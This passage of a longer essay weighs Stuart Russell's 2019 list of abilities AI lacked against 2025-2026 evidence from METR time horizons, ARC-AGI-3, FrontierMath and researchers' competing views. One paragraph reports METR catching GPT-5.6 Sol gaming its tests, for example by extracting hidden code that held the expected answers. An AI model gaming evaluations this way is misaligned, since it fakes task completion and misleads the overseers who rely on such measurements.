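Language models that use calculators, search engines and other programs are modular in a sense, but the arrangement is almost the reverse of what Russell expected, because the network makes the decisions and the more precise tools assist it.

Russell's prediction also favoured his own research, much as McCarthy's list had favoured logic. His group had created a language for combining logic with probability, and he often cites a system of this type that interprets seismic signals to monitor the nuclear test-ban treaty. That system reasons from well-understood physics, which suits the method unusually well, so its success is limited evidence about the rest of AI.

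### What Russell has said since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the essay appeared. Russell had partly foreseen such progress. In 2020 he told Woodson that this would probably be the decade "where we figure out language", and in the essay he wrote that search engines might soon answer questions from what they had read. But the progress came largely from scaling up the kind of network he considered inadequate.

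He still doesn't believe that scaling will supply the rest. In a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he doubted that chatbots based on large language models would lead to AGI, and said "We may have reached pretty much the plateau". Two months later, in the interview that Stellar Moments summarises, he said that several major breakthroughs were still missing. He rejected the claim that bigger language models would be enough, and the same claim that he said people made for models that use more computation on reasoning once the gains from size diminished. Both interviews came before GPT-6 Astra, and the suggestion of a plateau already looks doubtful given what OpenAI has released and announced since.

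In the February interview he relied mainly on two arguments. He repeated that programs can express far more than circuits. This objection is weaker against language models than it was against the image recognisers of 2019. A single pass through a language model is a circuit, but the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue for many more rounds. It can also write a payroll program and run it. He also argued that current systems may need billions of examples to learn what a person learns from four or five. Longer reasoning does not remove that inefficiency, though companies can tolerate it wherever examples are plentiful.

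Russell has become more pessimistic about what investment in AI will achieve. He had told Ford that the enormous resources going into the field would probably produce breakthroughs at a high rate. By 2026 he was calling the boom a bubble that would burst unless major breakthroughs came, because existing technology could not earn back an investment of about $3 trillion over three years. He estimated the spending at roughly 50 times that of the Manhattan Project. That is more than 150 times what McCarthy had asked for, and the industry has not waited for the conceptual breakthroughs he wanted first.

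It is less clear whether he has changed his mind about timing. Stellar Moments reports no new date to replace the eighty years he gave in 2019. The introduction to Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), the German version of Bomke's interview, says he explains why AI could soon replace even top managers. That sounds much sooner than the end of the century, but the wording is the newspaper's, and a machine might take over an executive's job without being able to do everything else people do.

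Russell's views have changed most clearly on how to prepare. In the McKinsey interview he opposed giving up on superintelligent AI, because people would lose its benefits, and hoped developers could be taught to design it differently. In October 2025 he was one of about 800 people who signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until it could be done safely. Three months later he told Handelsblatt that companies working towards AGI or superintelligence should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people.

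## Which of the missing abilities do AI systems have now?

In 2019, Russell listed four abilities that AI systems lacked. They now have one of these, understanding language, almost completely. They have also improved a lot at controlling their own thinking and working over long timescales. They have not made similar progress in cumulative learning, because most of what a system learns during a task is lost when the task ends. Russell set no pass mark for any of the four, so each of these judgments depends on what one counts as enough.

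### Understanding language

A reasonable standard is that a system can read an unfamiliar text and use its contents about as well as an educated adult. Researchers used to look for single questions that would show whether a machine could do this. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". The machine has to work out what "it" refers to. The answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase when only one word changes, so a program that relies only on which words tend to occur together should do little better than chance.

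By 2019, language models with some extra training on such sentences got more than 90% of them right. Hardly anyone concluded that the models understood language, because they wrote nonsense about other everyday matters. Failing a test like this shows that a system lacks something, but a system that passes may only have picked up regularities peculiar to those sentences.

Broader tests are better evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems in ten domains, each worth ten points. The reading and writing domain covers everything from recognising letters to understanding long documents and writing essays. In that domain, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) six points and GPT-5 (August 2025) all ten.

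AI systems show a similar strength in office work. OpenAI has measured how often its *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, complete its own researchers' assignments without help. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they completed an estimated 69% of communication tasks between August and October 2026, but only 43% of tasks building research infrastructure. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Good prose probably makes such mistakes harder to notice.

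Judging whether a text is any good is a harder test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments for the November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A reader who goes by the surface will overrate a bad argument that is fluent, grammatical and full of the right terms. Still, the result is better evidence of weak judgement than of a failure to understand language, because many people who understand English perfectly well are also poor judges of philosophy. By the standard of an educated adult, the language gap has closed.

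### Controlling one's own thinking

The second ability Russell identifies as missing is choosing between different kinds of thinking, putting effort where it will help and stopping when more thought isn't worthwhile. Early language models could do almost none of this. They did roughly the same amount of computation for each word, whether the word was "the" or the answer to a hard sum.

Writing out the steps gets round this limit. Instead of giving 38 × 47 at once, a model can first write that 38 × 40 is 1,520 and 38 × 7 is 266, and then it only has to add the two numbers to get 1,786. *Reasoning models* do this at length before they answer. Developers train them with a form of *reinforcement learning*, or learning from rewards. They give the model many problems whose answers a computer can check, let it make many attempts at each, and adjust its weights to make the steps in the successful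 attempts more probable. Models trained this way write more for hard problems than for easy ones, and often go back to check a step or abandon an approach that isn't working.

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12%.

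Two years later, models had solved nearly all of a much harder set of problems. FrontierMath is a test that Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports that the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when the tier appeared in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score in September 2026 as 98%, or all but one of the 43 problems in the current version. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

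The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole tier would be only about 9% on the sound problems, so the errors explain very little of the rise. The rise shows that models can direct a long chain of thought towards a definite answer, but not that they can choose which problems are worth working on, because the mathematicians had already chosen them.

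Russell complained that all of AlphaGo's thinking was of one kind. The best evidence that machines have got past this comes from a set of computer games that give the player no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when testers gave Astra a protected workspace in which it could write and run programs, it wrote separate ones for different tasks, including reading the board, predicting what would happen next, searching for routes and keeping notes. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding its way, added one for combat and another for the patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what it saw. This is the sort of mixture that Russell said nobody knew how to organise. The people whose scores set the human baseline had no such tools, so Astra's result can't be compared with theirs.

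Models still misjudge how much thinking they need. Users can usually set a reasoning model's effort, from none up to a maximum, but more effort doesn't always bring better results or cost more. In ARC Prize's standard test, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 35.2% with no reasoning, and only 17.5% at low effort. The run at maximum effort cost about $26,000 and the one without reasoning nearly $50,000, probably because Astra needed far more moves when it didn't reason. Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, which suggests that it can't reliably detect when its reasoning is good enough to act on.

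### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

These games belong to ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests from ARC Prize. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A player sees an abstract scene and a few controls, with no explanation of the rules or the goal. The player has to learn how the scene behaves by experimenting, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels of a game build on earlier ones, so the test measures a modest version of the cumulative learning that Russell wanted.

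People can solve all the games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A machine that finishes by trying everything will need many more actions, so it will score lower.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI was surprised that its GPT-5.6 Sol also did badly, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model. With two settings changed, Sol's scores tripled, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on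 the public leaderboard had got past the first.

The settings determine what a model remembers between moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes for itself and loses the reasoning behind its last move. OpenAI's setup preserves that reasoning and compresses the older parts when the record becomes too long, a process developers call *compaction*.

ARC Prize tested Astra under both arrangements in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that uses OpenAI's memory features. The second harness also cost less to run, about $19,000 against $26,000, and in games that both harnesses solved, it used about half as many tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the memory features and no reasoning effort, Astra still scored 96.7%, far more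 than at maximum effort without them, so in these games being able to reuse earlier work helped more than thinking longer.

The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both on the standard harness. Many reports, including one by TNW, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness, which overstates the progress. The improvement within a few months is still very large, and 62.7% is more than a hundred times the best score in March.

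Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to Astra's higher score, 99.9%, because it relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. But ARC Prize ran that test itself, and anyone who uses Astra through OpenAI gets a system with a memory, so the score fairly measures what the product can do in these games. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The standard test also measures how well a model selects what to write down, and Astra evidently often left out something it later needed.

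With its memory intact, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead here, because it thought machines would need more exploration to learn a game even when they could eventually solve it. Russell made a similar point with his example of the child and the giraffe. People no longer have that lead over a model that has finished its training, at least in small artificial worlds. Training still takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

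The games are also much tidier than most things people have to learn. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite goal. ARC Prize says that solving them is therefore not proof of AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### What a model keeps when the task ends

Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game, and its weights did not change as it played. To have the cumulative learning that Russell says is missing, a system would have to keep what it learns, use it to learn something harder, and still know both a year later.

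Hendrycks and colleagues test for part of this in their domain of long-term memory storage, which covers whether a system can take in new information, such as a fact or a story, and still have it in later sessions. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of ten. Both scored four out of ten for retrieving what they had learned in training, where they lost points for *hallucinations*, or confident false statements. The overall score rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, but none of that gain came from either kind of long-term memory.

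The obvious remedy, continuing to train the model while people use it, is difficult because neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. In a well-known 1989 experiment, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. It rapidly forgot the first set of sums as it learned the second. The same weights store everything a network has learned, so adjusting them for a new task also changes its answers to old ones. Developers reduce this forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, which is manageable when they train a model every few months but much harder if it has to learn from each customer every day.

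Companies mostly give the model more to read instead of changing its weights. Developers call the amount of text a model can consult at once its *context window*. Suppose the new employee at the insurer's claims office reads and writes 20,000 words a day. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 English words, so a complete record of her work would fill it in less than eight weeks. After that, a person or a program has to decide what to leave out.

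Compaction and written notes delay this problem, and for many jobs they may be good enough. But the model must decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. In her third week, our employee may see a manager accept a late claim from a flood victim without realising that it matters. Two months later, after a second such case, she realises that there is an unwritten rule. A model working from a summary will miss the rule if the summary recorded only that it had processed 40 claims that day. The model could search the full record, but it would need some reason to look for floods.

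Notes also preserve facts better than skills. A person who has read an excellent book about playing the violin still can't play the violin, because practice changes her in ways reading doesn't. A model that rereads a description of how an expert handles difficult customers is in a somewhat similar position. But models are much better than people at acting on written instructions, so nobody knows how much this limits them.

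METR's measurements give a rough idea of how much experience with a project speeds up work. The tasks come with all the necessary information, and the people METR times are skilled but new to the project. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project may need far less time, perhaps only a tenth in some cases. An AI system that can do whatever a capable newcomer can do is extremely useful, but it does not become familiar with a project by working on it, as a person does.

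### How METR measures long tasks

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of progress on planning over long timescales, the gap that mattered most to Russell. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It rates a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human expert, and an AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

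METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and measures a task's length by the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. It has the AI system attempt each task six times and checks the results automatically. The system usually succeeds at nearly all the short tasks and fails at more of the longer ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve to these results, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success.

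A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes an expert. The system may finish much faster, so the horizon does not mean that it can work alone for two hours. Its chance of success also differs between tasks of similar length, and is not even on every two-hour task. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

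| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth a year. Since 2024 it has doubled about every four months or faster, or at least eightfold growth a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* shows that this surprised even people who follow the figures closely. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, but by February Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12.

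Individual readings are much less certain than the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose from two hours and 17 minutes to three hours and 34 minutes when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, although the model had not changed. In March METR corrected a calculation error that had inflated the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and the table's values for GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 predate that correction. Cotra says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

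METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Finding where a curve crosses 50% requires tasks on both sides of the crossing, and the original set had none longer than 16 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon is somewhere beyond them, and the estimate of where depends on the curve's shape on the shorter tasks. The lengths of the longer tasks are also doubtful, because METR had timed people on only five of the January set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. "At least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit and not a sound basis for calculating a growth rate.

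Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. For example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. They are a sign of ingenuity, but the horizon is a poor measure of whether a system can do long tasks if it gets the answers without doing them.

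### Why half the time is not enough

Most employers would want an assistant to succeed more than half the time. According to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The same curve gives a rough estimate of how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. For GPT-5, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% (odds of four to one) meant halving the task length about two and a half times. On a curve of this shape, a 99% success rate (odds of 99 to one) requires about eight halvings from the 50% length, which brings it down to roughly half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks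 could ruin the result. The half minute is therefore an extrapolation, but it explains how the same model can complete a morning's work and still make mistakes in trivial tasks.

Errors also accumulate. An agent that has an 80% chance of completing each stage of a five-stage project will complete the whole project about a third of the time. If the chance is 50% per stage, it will do so about 3% of the time. People make mistakes at every stage of long projects but still manage them because they notice and correct most of the mistakes. METR's longer tasks test this ability to some extent. A typical example is finding the faults in a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

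By November, METR had a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. A work week is a plausible next step after 16 hours, but for now the exact length is even less reliable than the earlier readings, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

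METR also gave models the open-ended task of designing new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models had improved somewhat, since METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Designing such tests comes closest to the ability Russell thought was missing. A model that has read millions of descriptions of how people repair software can borrow the intermediate steps, just as Russell borrowed the Metro and the PhD, but for a new kind of experiment it has to work out which steps are worth taking. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

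### From test tasks to ordinary work

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in July 2025 the best models had horizons of an hour or more on many tests of programming and reasoning, but only about two minutes when they had to operate a computer through its screen, as a person does. Poor software for controlling the computer may partly explain the short horizon. OpenAI now claims the best results in this area for Astra, so the two-minute figure is out of date, but a long horizon in programming still doesn't imply a similar one elsewhere.

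Even programming is messier in a company than in a test. METR found that its agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a computer checked whether it passed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's researchers' real tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 35% for launching it and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

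In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's chart misleads people about what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure includes a generous adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that follow METR's method would be roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

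Much of this difference arises because METR times newcomers. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. The messiness of real work could easily explain the remaining factor of three or four. Naam's figures are good evidence that a manager can't give an AI system a day's work and expect it to be right, but they don't show that METR has measured its own tasks wrongly.

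Naam also argues that agents are improving much more slowly at real work than the chart suggests. He may well be right at an 80% success rate, but OpenAI's figures show rapid progress at lower rates. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. If the tasks were comparable, the length agents could manage at those lower rates more than doubled in seven months. The length of the tasks agents can take on seems to be growing faster than their reliability, and a person still has to check the results.

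### Four gaps and an older one

In his 2007 article, McCarthy called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness". He thought Go was hard for them because a player has to divide the board into separate fights, analyse each one and then consider how they affect each other. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, although its programmers had not written instructions for doing this.

Closing that gap did not give machines a human understanding of the game. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat one of the best Go programs in 14 games out of 15. He slowly surrounded one of the program's groups while drawing its moves elsewhere, a trick researchers had discovered with the help of another program. A human player of much lower rank would have seen the danger. Machines are now far better than people in nearly every game of Go, so the gap counts as closed. But a system can exceed the human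 level on average and still fail in ways no competent person would. The same caution applies to the verdicts on Russell's four abilities.

| Ability | Verdict | Evidence for progress | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | Closed | GPT-5 gets full marks for reading and writing from Hendrycks and colleagues | Human-level judgement of philosophical arguments |
| Controlling one's own thinking | Narrowed | FrontierMath Tier 4 rises from about 5% to 98% in 14 months; Astra writes its own mixture of tools | A sense of how much thinking is enough: Astra does worse with a little reasoning than with none |
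| Cumulative learning | Open | Astra learns new games in fewer actions than people when it can keep its earlier work | Lasting memory: GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for storing new information |
| Long timescales | Narrowed | The 50% time horizon grows from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours in three years | Reliability in real work, and useful designs for new research |
| Playing Go | Closed | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in 2016 | Resistance to tricks that a human player would notice |

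## Will present methods be enough, or are new ideas needed?

Researchers largely agree that today's AI systems can't learn on the job and are unreliable at long tasks, but they disagree about how to fix these problems. Some expect more computing power and training to be enough, others think one or two discoveries are missing, and a few want to start again from a different kind of system.

### The case for carrying on

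Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still holds a view he formed in 2017, which he calls the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" (*Dario Amodei*, 2026). On this view, progress depends on only a few things, mainly computing power, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps producing improvement as training grows. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now improving with scale just as *pre-training*, the initial training on text, did.

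Amodei's best argument is that he held this view before the progress happened. In the same interview with Patel, he said the technology's exponential growth had gone about as he expected. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that models took only four years to go from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Critics who said in those years that AI would never get past a particular limit have often been wrong. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no system trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he thought the fact was too obvious for anyone to write down. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions of this kind.

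Narrow training has also become general before, once there was enough of it. OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 on about 7,000 unpublished books, and trained GPT-2 the next year on eight million web pages. GPT-2 could summarise, answer questions and translate a little, although nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks. Companies are now widening the range of tasks they use for reinforcement learning, and may get a similar result.

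The main difficulty for Amodei is that a trend can continue without producing every ability. A model trained on a thousand jobs may be very good at them and still learn nothing from its first month in a new one. In a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei said that nobody knows yet whether continual learning is needed, but he doubted that it necessarily was. If a model already has most of the knowledge a job requires, it may be able to get the rest by reading the company's files. That would probably work for tax law, which is written down and much the same everywhere, but less well for the unwritten rules of one claims office.

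OpenAI's leaders are similarly confident. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI" as people had traditionally understood the term. That October its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that deep learning systems might be less than a decade from superintelligence. Both statements imply that OpenAI already knows the general route, though neither rules out a need for new ideas.

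The AI Futures forecasters fit this position only loosely. They do expect new ideas. Their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has a stage called "algorithmic breakthroughs", in which models gain a richer memory than written notes by passing their internal numerical states forward. Unlike McCarthy, they think that a large research effort produces ideas fairly steadily, especially once AI systems do much of the work, and that new ideas can therefore be forecast.

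### One or two more ideas

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, admits that something is missing, which is more credible because he has much the same commercial interests as Amodei. Fortune (2026) reports that when he appeared with Amodei at Davos in January, Hassabis said AGI might come within the decade, but not from models built exactly like today's. He told Big Technology that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", and suggested continual learning, better memory and more efficient context windows that keep what is important instead of storing everything.

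He has named other gaps elsewhere. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post from December 2025, adds *world models*, which are internal models a system can use to predict how things will behave. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he mentioned long-term planning and consistency. That makes at least five missing abilities but only one or two missing breakthroughs, so some of the abilities would have to share a solution. Continual learning, memory and efficient context may well share one, since all three require a system to decide what to keep.

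Hassabis expects the missing ideas to add to language models rather than replace them. The AI Corner quotes him as saying he cannot imagine people realising in a couple of years that "this was a dead end".

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar list in October 2025. He said that agents couldn't learn continually, didn't work well enough with images and other media, and were poor at using a computer. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable. He also wanted developers to separate a model's ability to think from the facts it has memorised, and he complained that reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each attempt.

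Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, explained that last complaint to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps to solve a problem and then receive a single grade, which training applies to every step. The model learns nothing until it has finished. A *value function* would estimate along the way how well the attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows she has made a mistake before the game ends. Similarly, a model that abandons a line of proof after a thousand steps could learn immediately not to try it next time.

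Sutskever expects value functions to be useful, but says developers could get the same results without them, only more slowly. Value functions would therefore count as an engineering breakthrough under the earlier distinction between engineering and conceptual breakthroughs. He thinks the fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He says today's models resemble the first student but are even more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This might explain why a model that did very well on tests could introduce a second bug while fixing the first, and then bring back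 the first while fixing the second.

Supporters of scaling can reply that the comparison with people is unfair. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but only because hundreds of millions of years of evolution have equipped her to see and move, while a model has to gain the equivalent abilities through pre-training. Sutskever accepts this argument for vision. He thinks that at five, when he was crazy about cars, he could already recognise them well enough to drive. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, although their ancestors did neither, and he infers that people have a better general method of learning than models do.

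This is a good argument against the idea that people rely on inherited *knowledge* of each subject. It is weaker against the idea that evolution produced the general method itself through a long and wasteful search. Very large training runs might repeat that search without anyone understanding the result. McCarthy allowed for something similar when he said that an evolving system might reach human level "without the understanding". Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games also suggests that a trained model can learn some new things as efficiently as people do.

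Sutskever says he has an idea of how to make machines learn like people, but he won't describe it because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion on the promise of doing something different, so he has as much financial interest in his view as Amodei has in his. The Decoder (2025) reports that three days after the interview, he clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but "something important" would still be missing. This version of his view is compatible with almost any amount of progress.

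Sutskever points out that a human being would not count as an AGI if the term meant knowing how to do every job, since people rely on learning as they go. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. With this goal, his claim that present methods are not enough is easier to test, because it would be wrong if a model trained by those methods could learn an unfamiliar trade as quickly as a person.

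### A different foundation

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he still did not think language models were a viable path to human-level intelligence.

LeCun wants machines to learn mainly from video and other sensory data. Predicting a video pixel by pixel would waste most of a system's capacity on details such as the movement of every leaf in the wind. His design therefore converts the current view and the view a moment later into compact descriptions, and learns to predict the later description from the earlier one. The system can ignore the leaves and still predict that a broken branch will fall. It can also plan by predicting and comparing the results of different actions.

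LeCun supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second. By this estimate, she has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes before learning to read, about as much data as all the text used to train the largest language models. This visual data is also of a kind that text largely leaves out.

The obvious objection is that children born blind grow up just as intelligent, with far less data. LeCun can answer that touch and hearing also provide a great deal of data, and that repetition in sensory data helps a learner find what is constant. His failed prediction about the table is harder to answer, because it shows that text contains more everyday physics than he thought. His argument is stronger for physical work than for the intellectual work that most definitions of AGI require.

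In its 2025 report's chapter on robots and other embodied systems, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) argued that a system can't learn how to act by passively watching video. It argued that the system has to test its beliefs about cause and effect by doing things and seeing what happens.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, holds a similar view. In a September 2025 interview he called language models a dead end because they learn what a person would say but get no feedback from the world on whether those words are right. He wants a system that has goals, acts, observes the results and keeps learning from them for as long as it runs.

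The history of Go supports him. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on games by strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. But Go has simple rules and a clear winner, and a machine can play millions of games a day. Nobody can test millions of ways to run a hospital, so starting from human writing has obvious advantages there.

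Reasoning models also learn from the results of their own attempts, which seems to give Sutton much of what he asked for. But he objects to adding this kind of learning to a model first trained to imitate people, because he thinks methods that start from human knowledge have eventually held researchers back. Supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods using more computation outperform those that depend on human expertise. Sutton thinks language models may be outperformed in the same way, because they depend on a finite stock of human text.

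Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with *symbols*, meaning explicit rules and variables like those in algebra or an ordinary computer program. Networks are good at recognising patterns, while a symbolic rule such as "add the two numbers" works for every pair of numbers, including ones nobody has tried. Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", but it made some of its largest gains in the years that followed. In July 2025 he argued that he had been right, because the newest models did better when they could write and run programs, which are symbolic.

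Marcus has a point, but the large companies already sell networks that write their own programs when a task requires them. If that counts as the hybrid he wanted, the field has found it without changing foundations. If it doesn't, he needs to say what further combination would count and which task it would make possible.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has partly changed his view of language models but still thinks new ideas are needed. In June 2024 he called language models a detour from the road to AGI because they retrieved and recombined memorised patterns and did not adapt to new problems. That December OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on his first test, or 88% with much more computing power, while GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" that had adapted to tasks it had never seen, but wrote that no amount of extra computing power would have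 got GPT-4 to the same result.

### What three-quarters of researchers doubted

McCarthy was president of AAAI, one of the field's main professional societies, in the early 1980s. In March 2025 the society published a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, including Stuart Russell. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) notes that the report also draws on the society's survey of the wider research community. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

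TechSpot and other outlets reported this as 76% of 475 researchers, but far fewer people may have answered the question, because AAAI let respondents choose their topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, gives a figure of 36% for its own topic. If the share for AGI was between 31% and 55%, the 76% was about 110 to 200 people. Those who chose AGI may also have had unusually strong opinions about it.

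Two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in universities and only 19% in corporate research, while about a fifth were students. Few academics can train the largest models themselves, so the survey mostly excludes the people with the best access to unpublished results, as well as those with a financial reason to believe in scaling. The society also has a long history in the older, symbolic tradition. The Decoder noted that, among respondents who chose the reasoning questions, more than 60% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

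The timing matters even more, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Respondents couldn't take into account anything that happened in the following year and a half. Nobody appears to have asked a comparable group the same question since, so although many of the 76% may still hold the same opinion, we don't know whether they do.

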